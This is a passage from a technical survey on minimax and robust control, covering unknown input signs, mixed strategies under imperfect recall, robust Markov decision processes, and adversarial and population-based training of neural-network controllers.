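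Nussbaum's controller has similar weaknesses. Tryphon Georgiou and Malcolm Smith showed that a small lag can make it diverge. Psillakis (2014) describes their system in *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example*. The plant is dx/dt = bu, and the controller reads a lagged signal y instead of x, with dy/dt = M(x − y). The controller diverges for M > 1.

The growth rates at a fixed gain suggest why. Without the lag, a gain of a given size shrinks the state with the right sign as fast as it expands the state with the wrong sign. With the lag, when M = 4 and the gain's effect has size 100, the right sign shrinks the state at a rate of only 2 while the wrong sign expands it at a rate of 18, so phases with the right sign can no longer make up for phases with the wrong one.

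Psillakis studies a remedy by Ortega, Astolfi and Barabanov that adds a term proportional to y² to the controller's memory variable. In simulations with M = 4, the remedy stabilised the plant above using the gain function z cos z. An unstable plant needed z² cos z, whose oscillations grow faster with |z|.

Steady disturbances cause a different problem, even when the controller knows the sign. Berger and colleagues consider dx/dt = u + d with u = −kx, where the gain k grows at the rate x². For one disturbance d that approaches 3, the state shrinks as (1 + t)^(−1/3), but the gain never stops growing. At t = 999 the state is 0.1 and the gain is 27. Freezing the gain whenever |x| is below a chosen tolerance prevents this, but brings x only to within that tolerance of zero. The same change works when the sign is unknown.

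Coefficients that vary over time require a different gain function. *Extremum Seeking Nonlinear Regulator with Concurrent Uncertainties in Exosystems and Control Directions* (2023) cites a 2019 counterexample by Chen in which existing Nussbaum functions fail for time-varying coefficients or several inputs. The disturbance can make the actuator strong when the gain has the wrong sign and weak when it has the right one. The "enhanced" functions in *Adaptive Control with Global Exponential Stability for Parameter-Varying Nonlinear Systems* (2022) counter this because the total area of their positive phases repeatedly exceeds that of their negative phases by any given factor, and vice versa. For z² cos z, the ratio of the two areas tends to 1.

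### Learning the sign against worst-case noise

Rantzer (2020), in *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems*, lets the disturbance choose the unknown plant once and a noise term w at every step, with a penalty of γ²w² per step, as in the linear-quadratic games. When the input sign is unknown, the controller adds up how well the observed motion matches the expected effect of its past commands. If the total is negative, the controller reverses its gain.

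Rantzer tests this on a double integrator, a plant whose input sets its acceleration. When the sign changed at step 10 of a simulation, the controller took longer to adapt than at the start, because the old data still supported the old sign. The worst-case noise grows exponentially, which keeps the current state large relative to past data and prevents the controller from identifying the sign with confidence. Even so, the ratio of error to noise stays below a guaranteed bound, because the game's objective penalizes the disturbance for this noise.

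The controller can store one fixed-size matrix that summarises its history instead of the whole history. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (Kjellqvist and Rantzer, 2024) extends this kind of summary to controllers that measure only some outputs, provided the set of possible plants is finite.

Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, calculates how much the unknown sign costs. In one dimension the next state is ax + bu + w, where a has known size α, b is 1 or −1, and the disturbance chooses both signs. The cost adds up x² − γ²w², with no charge for control. If the protagonist knew both signs, it could cancel ax exactly, and any γ of at least 1 would keep the cost finite. Without that knowledge, the condition is

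γ ≥ α + √(1 + α²).

For a plant that doubles its state at each step, γ must be at least 4.24, so the penalty on noise, γ², must be about 18 times higher. Glenn Vinnicombe had already proved that this level is sufficient in one dimension and conjectured that it is necessary. Rantzer proves the conjecture. He notes that two inequalities in the paper need further elaboration, but both are in the proof of sufficiency.

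The optimal controller in this game sometimes randomises, unlike the protagonist with a fixed gain. When past data favour neither sign, it pushes with full strength in a random direction, so that the next state, apart from noise, is 0 or 2ax with equal probability. Its mean square is then 2a²x², whereas a predictable push would risk 4a²x². Not pushing would give only a²x² but reveal nothing about b. The information gained grows with u², which makes the total cost nonconvex in the command, so the convexity argument against randomising no longer applies.

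Rantzer's 2026 paper extends the approach to plants with one input whose effect is uncertain in both sign and size. In the paper's simulation, the unstable part of the state is small at first, and the controller does nothing for three steps because learning isn't yet worthwhile. It then randomises for a single step and quickly learns the input's effect.

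## Stochastic policies that cannot remember their own draws

A neural-network controller often outputs a probability distribution over actions, such as a Gaussian, and draws a fresh action from it at every step. Such a stochastic policy is still one pure policy, because the network's weights fix the probabilities in every state. A player using a mixed strategy instead draws one policy before the run and follows it throughout. When deterministic policies have no equilibrium, fresh draws at each step are sometimes enough to provide one, but some games require a mixed strategy.

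### When fresh draws are enough

The two players observe the state s and choose actions u and w at the same time, and the game then moves to a random next state s′. The total cost is the sum of the step costs c(s, u, w), discounted by γ. Shapley (1953) introduced games of this kind in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe them as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's games have a chance of stopping at every step instead of a discount. If that chance is at least q and no step costs more than M in absolute value, the expected total is at most M/q (lecture notes, *Shapley's Stochastic Games*).

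Shapley proved that such a game has an equilibrium in stationary policies, whose probabilities depend only on the current state. Suppose we have a guess v(s′) for the cost of the rest of the game. The current step is then a one-shot game with cost

c(s, u, w) + γ E[v(s′)].

With finitely many actions, this game has a mixed value by von Neumann's theorem. Replacing v(s) with that value in every state multiplies the largest error in the guess by at most γ, so repeating the replacement converges to one function v\*. If the protagonist draws its action in each state from its optimal distribution for the one-shot game, the expected cost of the step plus γ v\*(s′) is at most v\*(s), whatever the disturbance does. Adding up these inequalities along the run bounds the expected total by v\* at the start, even against a disturbance that remembers everything. The same argument with the roles reversed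 shows that the disturbance can guarantee at least this amount.

Maitra and Parthasarathy extended the theorem in 1970 to states and actions in compact metric spaces, as *Discounted, Positive, and Noncooperative Stochastic Games* recounts. The running cost must be continuous, and the expected value of any continuous function of the next state s′ must vary continuously with s, u and w. Each one-shot game is then continuous, so Glicksberg's theorem gives it a mixed value. The extension covers a robot with continuous torques, provided its states stay in a compact set.

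Suppose both players choose A or B at every step, and the protagonist loses 1 whenever the choices differ. For γ = 0.9 and deterministic policies, the upper value is 10 and the lower value is 0. If both players toss a fresh fair coin at every step, neither can gain by changing policy alone, and the value is 5.

None of this requires the total cost to be convex in the policy. Suppose a robot drives along a corridor with two side turnings. It passes the first with probability x and, if it gets that far, the second with probability y. If reaching the end costs 1 and turning off costs nothing, the expected cost is xy. The policies (1, 0) and (0, 1) both cost 0, but their average, (1/2, 1/2), costs 1/4. The cost is therefore not even quasi-convex, so Sion's theorem does not apply to whole policies. Shapley's proof still works because it uses a minimax theorem only within a single step, where the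 expected cost is linear in each player's probabilities.

### Two actions that must agree

Now suppose the disturbance chooses a letter, A or B, possibly at random, and keeps it for the whole episode. The protagonist acts twice, without observing the letter or remembering its first action. Its loss is 0 if both actions match the letter and 1 otherwise. Shapley's theorem does not apply because the protagonist can't observe the letter, which is part of the state.

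Both steps look the same to the protagonist, so its policy is a single number p, the probability of playing A. The expected costs are

J(p, A) = 1 − p² and J(p, B) = 1 − (1 − p)².

The larger of the two costs is smallest at p = 1/2, which gives an upper value of 3/4. If the disturbance commits first and tosses a fair coin, the expected cost is 1 − p²/2 − (1 − p)²/2. The protagonist's best replies are p = 0 and p = 1, which both give a cost of 1/2. Uneven odds would help the protagonist, which could always choose the likelier letter. The lower value is therefore 1/2, and the gap is 1/4.

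A protagonist that tosses one coin before the episode, and then plays AA or BB, loses with probability 1/2 against either letter. If it draws each action afresh, the two actions disagree half the time, and a disagreement always loses. In longer episodes, where n actions must all match, the probability of losing with fresh draws rises to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or about 0.999 for n = 10, while it stays at 1/2 with a single toss.

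Suppose alternating best responses start at p = 0.6. The disturbance picks B, which makes the cost 0.84, and the protagonist moves to p = 0, which lowers the cost to 0. The disturbance switches to A, which raises the cost to 1, and the protagonist moves to p = 1. The disturbance then returns to B, and the cost keeps alternating between 1 and 0, a swing four times as large as the gap.

The policy with the best guarantee, p = 1/2, is not a best response even when the disturbance plays its own optimal coin toss. Against that coin toss, the cost is highest at p = 1/2, so small gradient steps also lead away from it.

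Knowing the current step does not help the protagonist. If it plays A with probability p₁ at the first step and p₂ at the second, it succeeds with probability p₁p₂ against A and (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) against B. The product of these probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4. Remembering the first action helps, because the protagonist can then choose that action by a coin toss and repeat it at the second step.

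### Kuhn's theorem and perfect recall

Harold Kuhn's theorem of 1953 explains the difference. A behaviour strategy is a policy that makes a separate draw at each decision. A player has perfect recall if it remembers everything it has observed and done. Kuhn proved that a player has perfect recall exactly when each of its mixed strategies has an equivalent behaviour strategy, meaning one that produces the same distribution of outcomes against every opponent. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) proves the equivalence for continuous action sets.

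At each decision, the equivalent behaviour strategy gives each action the probability that the mixed strategy would choose it, given the player's own past actions and observations. For an even mixture of AA and BB, the player first chooses A or B with probability 1/2 each, then repeats that action. A protagonist that has forgotten its first action must play A with the same probability whether it first played A or B.

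In the corridor, the robot's position serves as its memory. Under an even mixture of the policies (1, 0) and (0, 1), the robot drives past the first turning half the time. Only (1, 0) reaches the second turning, and it always turns off there, so the equivalent behaviour strategy is (1/2, 0). Both the mixture and this strategy have a cost of 0. Real machines often have this kind of memory too. For example, a robot that swerves left around an obstacle can see at the next step that it is on the left.

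*Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) studies players that forget only their own actions. The matching game belongs to this class if the protagonist has a step counter. The thesis *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* shows that for such players a mixed strategy makes up for the missing memory, because the player can fix all its actions in advance.

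Drawing a plan in advance does not always make up for forgotten observations. Suppose the protagonist sees the disturbance's letter at the first step, forgets it, and must name it at the second. The cost would be 0 if the protagonist remembered the letter, but without that memory no plan drawn in advance can guarantee a cost below 1/2.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that if the players can get close enough to equilibrium that neither can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, the gap is at most 2ε. So one player can gain at least 1/8 at every pair of policies in the matching game. The result holds for any family of strategies in a zero-sum game, including those represented by neural networks.

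It can be hard to determine whether a gap exists. According to *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, it is NP-hard to decide whether a game with imperfect recall has an equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues (2016), in *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall*, note that computing the best guaranteed policy is also NP-hard. Their algorithm approximates this policy within minutes in randomly generated games larger than toy examples, although the number of steps can grow exponentially with game size.

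### Which network classes can replace a mixture

A class of networks is convex in the useful sense if it is closed under mixing, meaning that for every mixture of its members, some single member has the same expected cost against every disturbance. The protagonist then gains nothing by mixing, so the upper value equals the mixed value, if the game has one. If the disturbance's class is also closed under mixing, the lower value equals the mixed value too, and the gap is zero. Convexity in the weights does not guarantee closure under mixing, because averaging the weights of two networks may produce a network that behaves like neither.

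A policy class can have an equilibrium even if it is not closed under mixing. For example, when a run revisits a state, a stationary policy can't reproduce a single coin toss between "always A" and "always B", but Shapley's theorem still shows that the game has a value in stationary policies. Without closure or a theorem like Shapley's, the game's upper and lower values may differ.

Sharing parameters between decisions can create a gap between the lowest cost a stochastic policy can guarantee and the lower value. Suppose the disturbance places a charging dock either in a corridor's first side turning or at its far end, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 if it misses the dock. If the network gives the same probability p of driving on at both turnings, the robot finds the dock with probability 1 − p when it is in the first turning and p² when it is at the far end. These are equal at p = (√5 −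 1)/2, which gives the lowest expected cost the network can guarantee, about 0.618. A single coin toss between always turning off and always driving on guarantees 1/2, which is also the lower value. With separate outputs for the two turnings, the network could also guarantee 1/2 by driving on with probability 1/2 at the first and always at the second.

Aliased observations have the same effect. If the two turnings look identical to the robot's camera, even a very large network has to treat them alike. A step counter would solve the problem here, though it did not in the matching game.

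The shape of the output distribution can also be too restrictive. In the squared-action game with α = 0.1, the protagonist's equilibrium strategy chooses full thrust in either direction with equal odds. Suppose its network instead outputs a Gaussian with a mean m between −1 and 1 and a fixed standard deviation σ. If we ignore the limits on the action itself, the expected cost is

1 − (0.9m + 0.1b)² − 0.81σ².

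The noise lowers the cost by the same amount for every m and b, so the gap stays at 0.17. A network that also learns σ can do better if the motors clip commands to [−1, 1]. With m = 0 and σ = 10, about 92% of the draws result in full thrust in one direction or the other. The guaranteed cost is then about 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the best deterministic action.

A deterministic network makes no random draws, but if it has memory, it can use randomness from its surroundings. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which each run begins in one of two states at random, with no effect on what follows. At every second step, the policy chooses between two actions. One leads to a cost of 1 and the other to a cost of −1, and the disturbance sets the probability of which action gets which cost. For γ = 0.9, the lowest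 expected cost that a deterministic policy without memory can guarantee is 3.84. A policy that remembers the starting state can always use the first action if the run began in one state and the second action if it began in the other. Its expected cost is 0, unless the disturbance remembers the starting state too.

### Uncertainty coupled across states

A Markov decision process is the one-player version of Shapley's game. In a robust Markov decision process, the disturbance chooses the transition probabilities from an uncertainty set and, in the basic model, keeps them for the whole run. Whether min and max can be swapped depends on the shape of that set.

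Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls the set of possible transition probabilities s-rectangular if the disturbance can choose the probabilities in each state independently of those in other states. If the set is also convex and compact, the upper and lower values over stationary stochastic policies are equal. The protagonist then can't improve its guarantee by remembering the past. As in Shapley's game, the total cost need not be quasi-convex in the policy, so the proof applies Sion's theorem to one state at a time. In each state, the protagonist needs to randomise over at most d + 1 actions, where d is the dimension of the disturbance's choice there. This bound resembles that of Bohnenblust and colleagues for convex games.

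One of Grand-Clément's examples has a single uncertain state with two exits. The first exit works with probability p and is worth 1, and the second works with probability 1 − p and is worth 2. If an attempt fails, the protagonist stays in the state. With γ = 1/2, the protagonist should try the first exit with probability √3 − 1 (about 0.732), which guarantees a cost of at most −0.845. The disturbance can guarantee a cost of at least −0.845 by setting p to the same value, √3 − 1.

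This result can fail when states are coupled, even if the set is convex. Suppose a robot chooses between two routes of two stages each, and incurs a loss of 1 only if both stages of its route fail. The disturbance picks one number θ between 0 and 1. Each stage fails with probability θ on the first route and 1 − θ on the second. If the robot commits first, its best policy is to choose a route by a fair coin toss, which gives an expected loss of θ²/2 + (1 − θ)²/2. The disturbance can raise this to 1/2 by choosing θ = 0 or θ = 1. If the disturbance commits first, its best choice is θ = 1/2, which gives an expected loss of only 1/4 on either route.

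This is the matching game with the roles reversed. At θ = 1/2, nature draws independently at each stage, so both stages fail with probability only 1/4. The disturbance could guarantee 1/2 by drawing θ = 0 or θ = 1 once and keeping it, but no single θ reproduces that mixture.

A designer could make the set rectangular by letting the disturbance choose all four failure probabilities separately. The disturbance would set them all to 1, so both values would be 1. This removes the gap but makes the guarantee twice as bad. Keeping the coupling, however, can make the worst case hard to compute. Grand-Clément shows that for a general convex set, evaluating the worst case of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard. With a compact rectangular set, the same task is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the disturbance makes the decisions.

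Some uncertainty sets do not have to be convex for an equilibrium to exist. If the disturbance can choose the probabilities separately for each state and action, it can prepare the worst outcome for every action in advance. It then gains nothing by waiting for the protagonist's choice, and deterministic policies are enough for an equilibrium. The probabilistic model of Tessler and colleagues had no gap for a similar reason.

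### Uncertainty fixed over time

The disturbance can also link different times, because its probabilities stay the same throughout the run. Grand-Clément credits Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem with proving in 2013 that the policy with the best guarantee may then need to depend on history. An example adapted from Wang and colleagues shows why. In a starting state, one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad state that costs 1. Both states lead back to the start. The disturbance decides once, before the run, which action leads to the good state.

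For γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy tosses a coin at every visit and has a cost of 2.37. A policy with memory has a cost of only 0.45, because it tosses a coin on the first visit, observes the result and chooses correctly from then on, much as the controller in the previous section tested the sign of its actuator. If the disturbance has to reveal its choice first, the cost is 0. The set is rectangular but not convex, because it contains only two points.

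Letting a memoryless policy depend on time can sometimes lower the cost it guarantees. In another example by Wang and colleagues, a memoryless policy that follows a fixed schedule guarantees a cost of −1.2, while the best stationary policy guarantees −1.

Wang and colleagues also give a condition under which the game's value does not depend on how much either player remembers. If the same function solves the Bellman equation in both orders of play, then min and max can be swapped in the whole game. This holds whether each player's choices depend on the full history, on the time and the state, or on the state alone, and all nine combinations have the same value. Convex action sets are sufficient if one player's sets are also compact. But if the protagonist is restricted to a nonconvex set of action distributions, the result can fail even when the disturbance's set is convex, as it did with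 the deterministic policies above.

For continuous states, *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (2024) finds that all nine combinations again have the same value if the disturbance sees the protagonist's current action.

In the example with the good and bad states, the designer can satisfy the condition by letting the disturbance choose any probability p between 0 and 1 that the first action is the good one. At p = 1/2, each visit to the starting state is an independent coin toss, so the protagonist learns nothing from earlier visits. Allowing every p gives the game an equilibrium in stationary policies, but it raises the lowest cost that a policy with memory can guarantee from 0.45 to 2.37. If the real machine is unknown but fixed, a designer who uses the convex model gets an equilibrium by protecting against a disturbance that will never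 occur.

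## Alternating training of neural-network agents: measured oscillation and the use of past opponents

An engineer who trains neural networks by trial and error can't compute exact best responses. The learning algorithm runs for a fixed number of steps, and runs from different random seeds often end at different policies. If two policies are trained this way against each other and the cost never settles, the game may lack a saddle point, or the training method may be causing the oscillation.

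### The 2017 training loop

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* applied alternating training to neural networks in simulated robot control. The policy and disturbance networks both start with random weights. The algorithm freezes the disturbance and improves the policy for a set number of updates, then freezes the policy and improves the disturbance, and repeats. The paper describes this loop as running "until convergence", but the experiments ran for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other robots.

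The disturbance pushes on chosen points of each robot's body. The table gives the return (higher is better) of the best policy from each method, with no disturbance present:

| Robot | Where the disturbance pushes | Adversarial training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,444 | 5,093 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 354 | 358 |
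| Hopper | Foot | 3,590 | 3,614 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5,854 | 5,418 |

The two methods' best policies differ little on three of the five robots, but across all 50 random seeds, adversarial training had a higher average return on every robot except the pendulum, which both methods solved. It also did better when the researchers froze each finished protagonist and trained a new disturbance against it.

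The paper takes the equality of min-max and max-min from earlier work on discounted games and aims for their common value. It doesn't check whether any pair of its networks attains that value. The gap between min-max and max-min may be small on these robots, because the pushes add to the motors' forces except where ground contact couples the two. The learning curves can't settle the question, since they show only the return without a disturbance, which could rise smoothly for 500 iterations even while the two policies cycled in response to each other.

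Kamalaruban and colleagues argued in 2020 that games between a policy and a disturbance might have no pure equilibrium, and they used mixed strategies instead. They claimed only that mixed strategies make training more stable.

### Rounds of training on a wind farm

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to train the two players, a protagonist and a disturbance. The simulated wind farm has two turbines in line with the wind. The front turbine slows the air that reaches the rear one, so turning it slightly away from the wind can raise the total power. The protagonist adjusts the angles of both turbines every ten seconds. The disturbance falsifies the sensor readings within limits, such as 10 degrees for wind direction and 4 m/s for wind speed. The score is the farm's power relative to a baseline that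 never steers the turbines away from the wind.

In the "arms race", which is the alternating procedure with approximate responses, each new protagonist trains only against the latest disturbance, and each new disturbance only against the latest protagonist. In the second scheme, which I call the pooled scheme, the protagonist trains against all earlier disturbances, with one drawn at random for each episode.

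In self-play, both players learn at the same time.

Quick and colleagues then used cross-play, running every protagonist from every round against every disturbance from the same scheme. In the arms race, each disturbance usually beat the protagonist it had trained against, and few protagonists beat the baseline against a broad range of disturbances. The protagonist from round 6 could no longer handle ordinary random sensor noise, and the one from round 9 could no longer work with correct readings. Protagonists from the pooled scheme did best with correct readings in nearly every round, but they too lost this ability after round 8.

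The self-play scores levelled off with the disturbance well ahead. Quick and colleagues read this as convergence, although they doubt that any of the schemes will truly converge. A plateau is weak evidence of an equilibrium, because training with small gradient steps can also settle in a game without a pure saddle point, as it did in the squared-action game.

The final comparison used the protagonist from each scheme with the best average across cross-play. The one chosen from the arms race came from round 7, and its worst result was 7.9% more power than the baseline. A controller trained only with random sensor noise lost 39% in its worst case. Cross-play therefore recovered a good controller that later training had moved away from.

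The 7.9% figure covers only a few disturbances that had trained against other protagonists, so a new disturbance trained against the round-7 controller could do more damage. Quick and colleagues warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results, so the ranking of the three schemes is tentative.

### When the disturbance is too strong to learn from

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, attribute unstable training to the alternating procedure itself, because the protagonist has to adapt to a new disturbance before it has finished learning to handle the old one. To address this, they give each player several critic networks and combine the critics' estimates to reduce the error.

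A 2026 paper from the same group, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, traces part of the problem to the states the protagonist visits. In a sample of 50,000 training steps on a simulated walking robot, many states had a low torso, poor balance and almost no forward speed. The disturbance kept knocking the robot over, and the protagonist learns little about walking from states in which the robot has fallen. The two critics' value estimates also differed more under attack. The algorithm trains on the lower estimate, so this difference makes its value estimates too low.

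The paper's method, RACER, penalises the disturbance when the robot is already close to falling. Across five seeds, weakening the disturbance in risky states gave higher and steadier returns than leaving it unchanged, while strengthening it there made training much less stable.

With the penalty, however, the disturbance no longer maximises the protagonist's cost, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the trained disturbance no longer represents the worst case. Better critics and gentler disturbances can bring each player closer to its best response, but they can't create a saddle point if the game has none.

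### Separating a chase from training noise

Bagunu (2026), in *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping–Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, studies a problem outside control by training an eavesdropper against a detector. Two parties send a secret key as quantum signals, and intercepting a signal tends to cause errors. The eavesdropper chooses which signals to intercept, and the detector chooses the error rate at which to abort the exchange. They train in turn for 20 rounds, each against a frozen opponent, and Bagunu records how often the detector catches each newly trained eavesdropper.

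Lag-one autocorrelation measures whether a high value tends to precede another high value or a low one. For a series y₁, …, yₙ with mean ȳ, it is

ρ = Σ (yₜ − ȳ)(yₜ₊₁ − ȳ) / Σ (yₜ − ȳ)².

Twenty values that alternate between two levels give −0.95, and 20 independent random values give about −0.05 on average. A clearly negative result therefore suggests that each player is reacting to the other's last move.

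The second measurement involves freezing one player and retraining its opponent several times from different random seeds. The game is the same in every run, so any spread in the results comes from training. If the results vary as much across seeds as they do from round to round, training noise alone could explain the round-to-round changes.

Bagunu applied both to five combinations of learning rule and background noise in the channel. The spreads below are standard deviations of the detection rate, in percentage points:

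| Learning rule | Channel noise | Spread over rounds 11–20 | Spread from retraining | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1% | 15.8 | 38.6 | −0.02 |
| Double Q-learning | 1% | 30.9 | 23.6 | −0.16 |
| Q-learning | 3% | 26.6 | 25.4 | −0.27 |
| Double Q-learning | 3% | 27.0 | 35.5 | −0.32 |
| SARSA | 3% | 17.5 | 8.3 | −0.33 |

At 1% channel noise, neither measurement distinguishes the movement from training noise. At 3%, all three autocorrelations are more than two standard errors below the value for independent draws, so some of the movement looks like a reaction. If the series were a strict alternation plus independent noise, the alternation would account for a little over a quarter of the variance at an autocorrelation of −0.3.

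Bagunu concludes that the swings are about as large as the training noise throughout. SARSA may be an exception, since its swings of 17.5 points are twice the retraining spread. But that spread is only a rough estimate from five retrained eavesdroppers. If their results are roughly normal, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 24 points, so it could be as large as SARSA's swings.

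Both measurements can miss a cycle. A series that repeats two high values and two low ones has an autocorrelation of about zero, so a value near zero does not rule out a cycle. In the squared-action game, alternating best responses produce a cost of exactly 0.36 after every disturbance update, so a log of those costs alone would be flat while both policies kept reversing. A useful log records the cost after each player's update and some measure of how the policies behave. Bagunu measures the detector's behavior and finds that between 18% and 39% of its relevant decisions change each round.

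### Three causes of oscillation and how to test for them

By the swing bound, the gap is at most S + 2e if the cost swings by S between consecutive updates and each response comes within e of the best possible cost. For example, if the swing is 0.05 and responses are accurate to 0.02, the gap is at most 0.09. A large swing does not imply a large gap, because it can also occur when the gap is zero.

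The certificate's weak point is e, because nobody knows its value for a neural network. Retraining from several seeds shows how far a typical run falls short of the best one found, but an even better policy may exist. The certificate's reliability therefore depends on how good the search for responses is.

Inexact responses are the easiest cause to check. An exact response never does worse than the player's previous policy against the same opponent, so if a protagonist's cost rises after its own update, or a disturbance's update lowers the cost, the response was inexact. Retraining against a fixed opponent then shows how much of the swing is noise. Longer training provides a further test. A swing caused by poor optimisation should shrink as the responses improve, but one caused by a gap can't become smaller than the gap.

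**An unstable update** can cause oscillation even when a saddle point exists and every response is exact. The linear-quadratic game with γ² = 1.2 was an example, and smaller moves by the protagonist cured it. The test is therefore to repeat training with smaller moves. If the players settle, the engineer should freeze the pair and train a strong new opponent against each member. For any pair (π, δ),

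V⁺ − V⁻ ≤ [highest cost against π] − [lowest cost against δ].

If the difference on the right is close to zero, the pair is close to a saddle point. This check also detects false convergence. In the squared-action game, training with small steps settles at a = 1 and b = −1, but the highest cost with a = 1 is 0.36 and the lowest with b = −1 is 0, so the pair is not a saddle point.

**A missing saddle point** is the hardest cause to establish, because the engineer has to show that no pair of pure policies forms one. One approach is to estimate the mixed value and then search for a single protagonist and a single disturbance that each guarantee it. If both exist, they form a pure saddle point. If a thorough search fails for either player, a gap is likely but not proven. Both searches are necessary because only the protagonist's fails in the squared-action game, and only the disturbance's fails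 in the bracing game.

### Fictitious play

The alternating procedure forgets every opponent except the latest. Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, keeps the whole history:

1. Each player starts with one policy.
2. The protagonist finds its best response to the average of all past disturbances, as if the disturbance drew one of them at random.
3. The disturbance finds its best response to the average of all past protagonist policies.
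4. Both players add their new policies to the history and return to step 2.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in a finite zero-sum game, the costs guaranteed by the averages of the players' past policies converge to the mixed value. The proof assumes exact best responses and exact averages, and convergence can be very slow. The players' latest policies may keep changing forever, even as these guaranteed costs converge.

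In the squared-action game with α = 0.1, suppose the protagonist starts at a = 1 and the disturbance replies with b = −1. The protagonist then moves to a = −1. Its history now contains each action once, so the disturbance gains nothing by pushing either way and plays b = 0. In the third round the protagonist repeats a = −1 and the disturbance plays b = 1. Drawing at random from the protagonist's three past actions keeps the expected cost at or below 0.24, whatever the disturbance does. After 11 rounds, with ties broken in favour of a = 1, the history contains a = 1 five times and a = −1 six times. Drawing from this history lowers the bound to 0.197, while the bound for any single action is still 0.36.

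The pooled scheme on the wind farm is a one-sided version of this. The protagonist trains against all past disturbances, but each disturbance trains only against the latest protagonist. The scheme produces a single controller instead of a mixture, and whether it works depends on the shape of the cost function.

Training against past opponents works well in the bracing game, where the best response to a set of past pushes is their average. Starting from p = 0.3, the disturbance's replies alternate between 1 and 0, and after 99 pushes the brace is at 0.505, with a worst-case cost of 0.255 compared with the ideal 0.25. In the squared-action game, the best response to any set of pushes is full thrust in one direction or the other, so enlarging the pool leaves the single controller's worst-case cost at 0.36.

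### Double oracle

Fictitious play gives every past policy equal weight, including poor ones from the start of training. Double oracle, introduced by Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum in 2003, chooses the weights by solving a small game:

1. Each player starts with a short list of policies.
2. The algorithm computes the cost of every pair on the two lists and finds the equilibrium of this restricted game, usually in mixed strategies.
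3. Each player searches its whole policy class for a best response to the opponent's mixture.
4. If either search finds an improvement, the new policy joins that player's list and the algorithm returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

The searches also bracket the mixed value. No disturbance can raise the expected cost against the protagonist's mixture above the worst case that the search finds, and no protagonist can push it below the best reply to the disturbance's mixture. The squared-action game, started from a = 1 and b = 1, takes four rounds:

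| Round | Protagonist's list | Disturbance's list | Restricted value | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, −1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1, −1 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

In round 3, both players toss a fair coin, so costs of 0 and 0.36 are equally likely and the average is 0.18. The disturbance can do slightly better by not pushing (b = 0), which gives a cost of 0.19. Adding b = 0 to the list raises the restricted value to 0.19. Neither player can improve further, so the process stops.

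This depends on the solver returning a probability of 0.5 for a = 1 in round 4. Any probability between 0.472 and 0.528 keeps the expected cost at or below 0.19 against the three listed pushes. If the solver returned 0.528, the disturbance could raise the expected cost to 0.1925 by choosing b = −0.5, and the algorithm would need more rounds to remove the 0.0025 error.

In a finite game with exact searches, double oracle always ends at an equilibrium, because every round before the last adds at least one policy and the number of policies is finite. In the worst case, it has to list every policy.

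With a continuum of policies, the method may never stop, but its two bounds can get as close together as required. Suppose the cost changes by at most L per unit of distance in either player's parameters. A new response within distance r of a listed policy can then improve on the restricted value by at most Lr. Bounded, finite-dimensional policy sets have room for only finitely many policies that are all at least r apart, so eventually both new responses lie within r of listed ones, and the two bounds differ by at most 2Lr.

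This argument is of little practical use for neural networks. An interval of length 2 has room for 21 policies spaced 0.1 apart. A ten-dimensional cube of the same width has room for more than 10¹³, and a network has thousands of weights. The method is practical only when a few well-chosen policies are enough, as in the squared-action game.

### Policy-space response oracles on simulated robots

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is double oracle with reinforcement learning in place of the exact search. Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced it in 2017. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues used it on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022).

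Before each run, the disturbance picks two parameters that define a probability distribution of horizontal forces. The simulator draws a new force from this distribution at every step and applies it to the robot's torso. Some parameter values make progress almost impossible, and an unrestricted disturbance would always choose them. Lanier and colleagues' method, FARR, therefore sets a minimum return and heavily penalises the disturbance for any parameters under which even a specially trained policy falls short of it.

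In each round, the algorithm trains one new protagonist against the current mixture of disturbances. It also adds three disturbances with random parameter settings, rather than best responses. It estimates the cost of each protagonist-disturbance pair from 100 simulated runs, then solves the restricted game by 2,000 steps of fictitious play to determine the weight of each disturbance.

Without the penalty, the disturbance chose the hardest settings, and the protagonist failed to learn. With it, the final disturbances were mixtures of settings at the edge of what a policy could handle and settings well within that limit. Lanier and colleagues measured each protagonist's worst result over a grid of feasible settings and reported that FARR trained the most robust protagonists. Training on uniformly random settings, or on those where the protagonist fell furthest short of the best achievable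 return, was competitive in only some of the tests.

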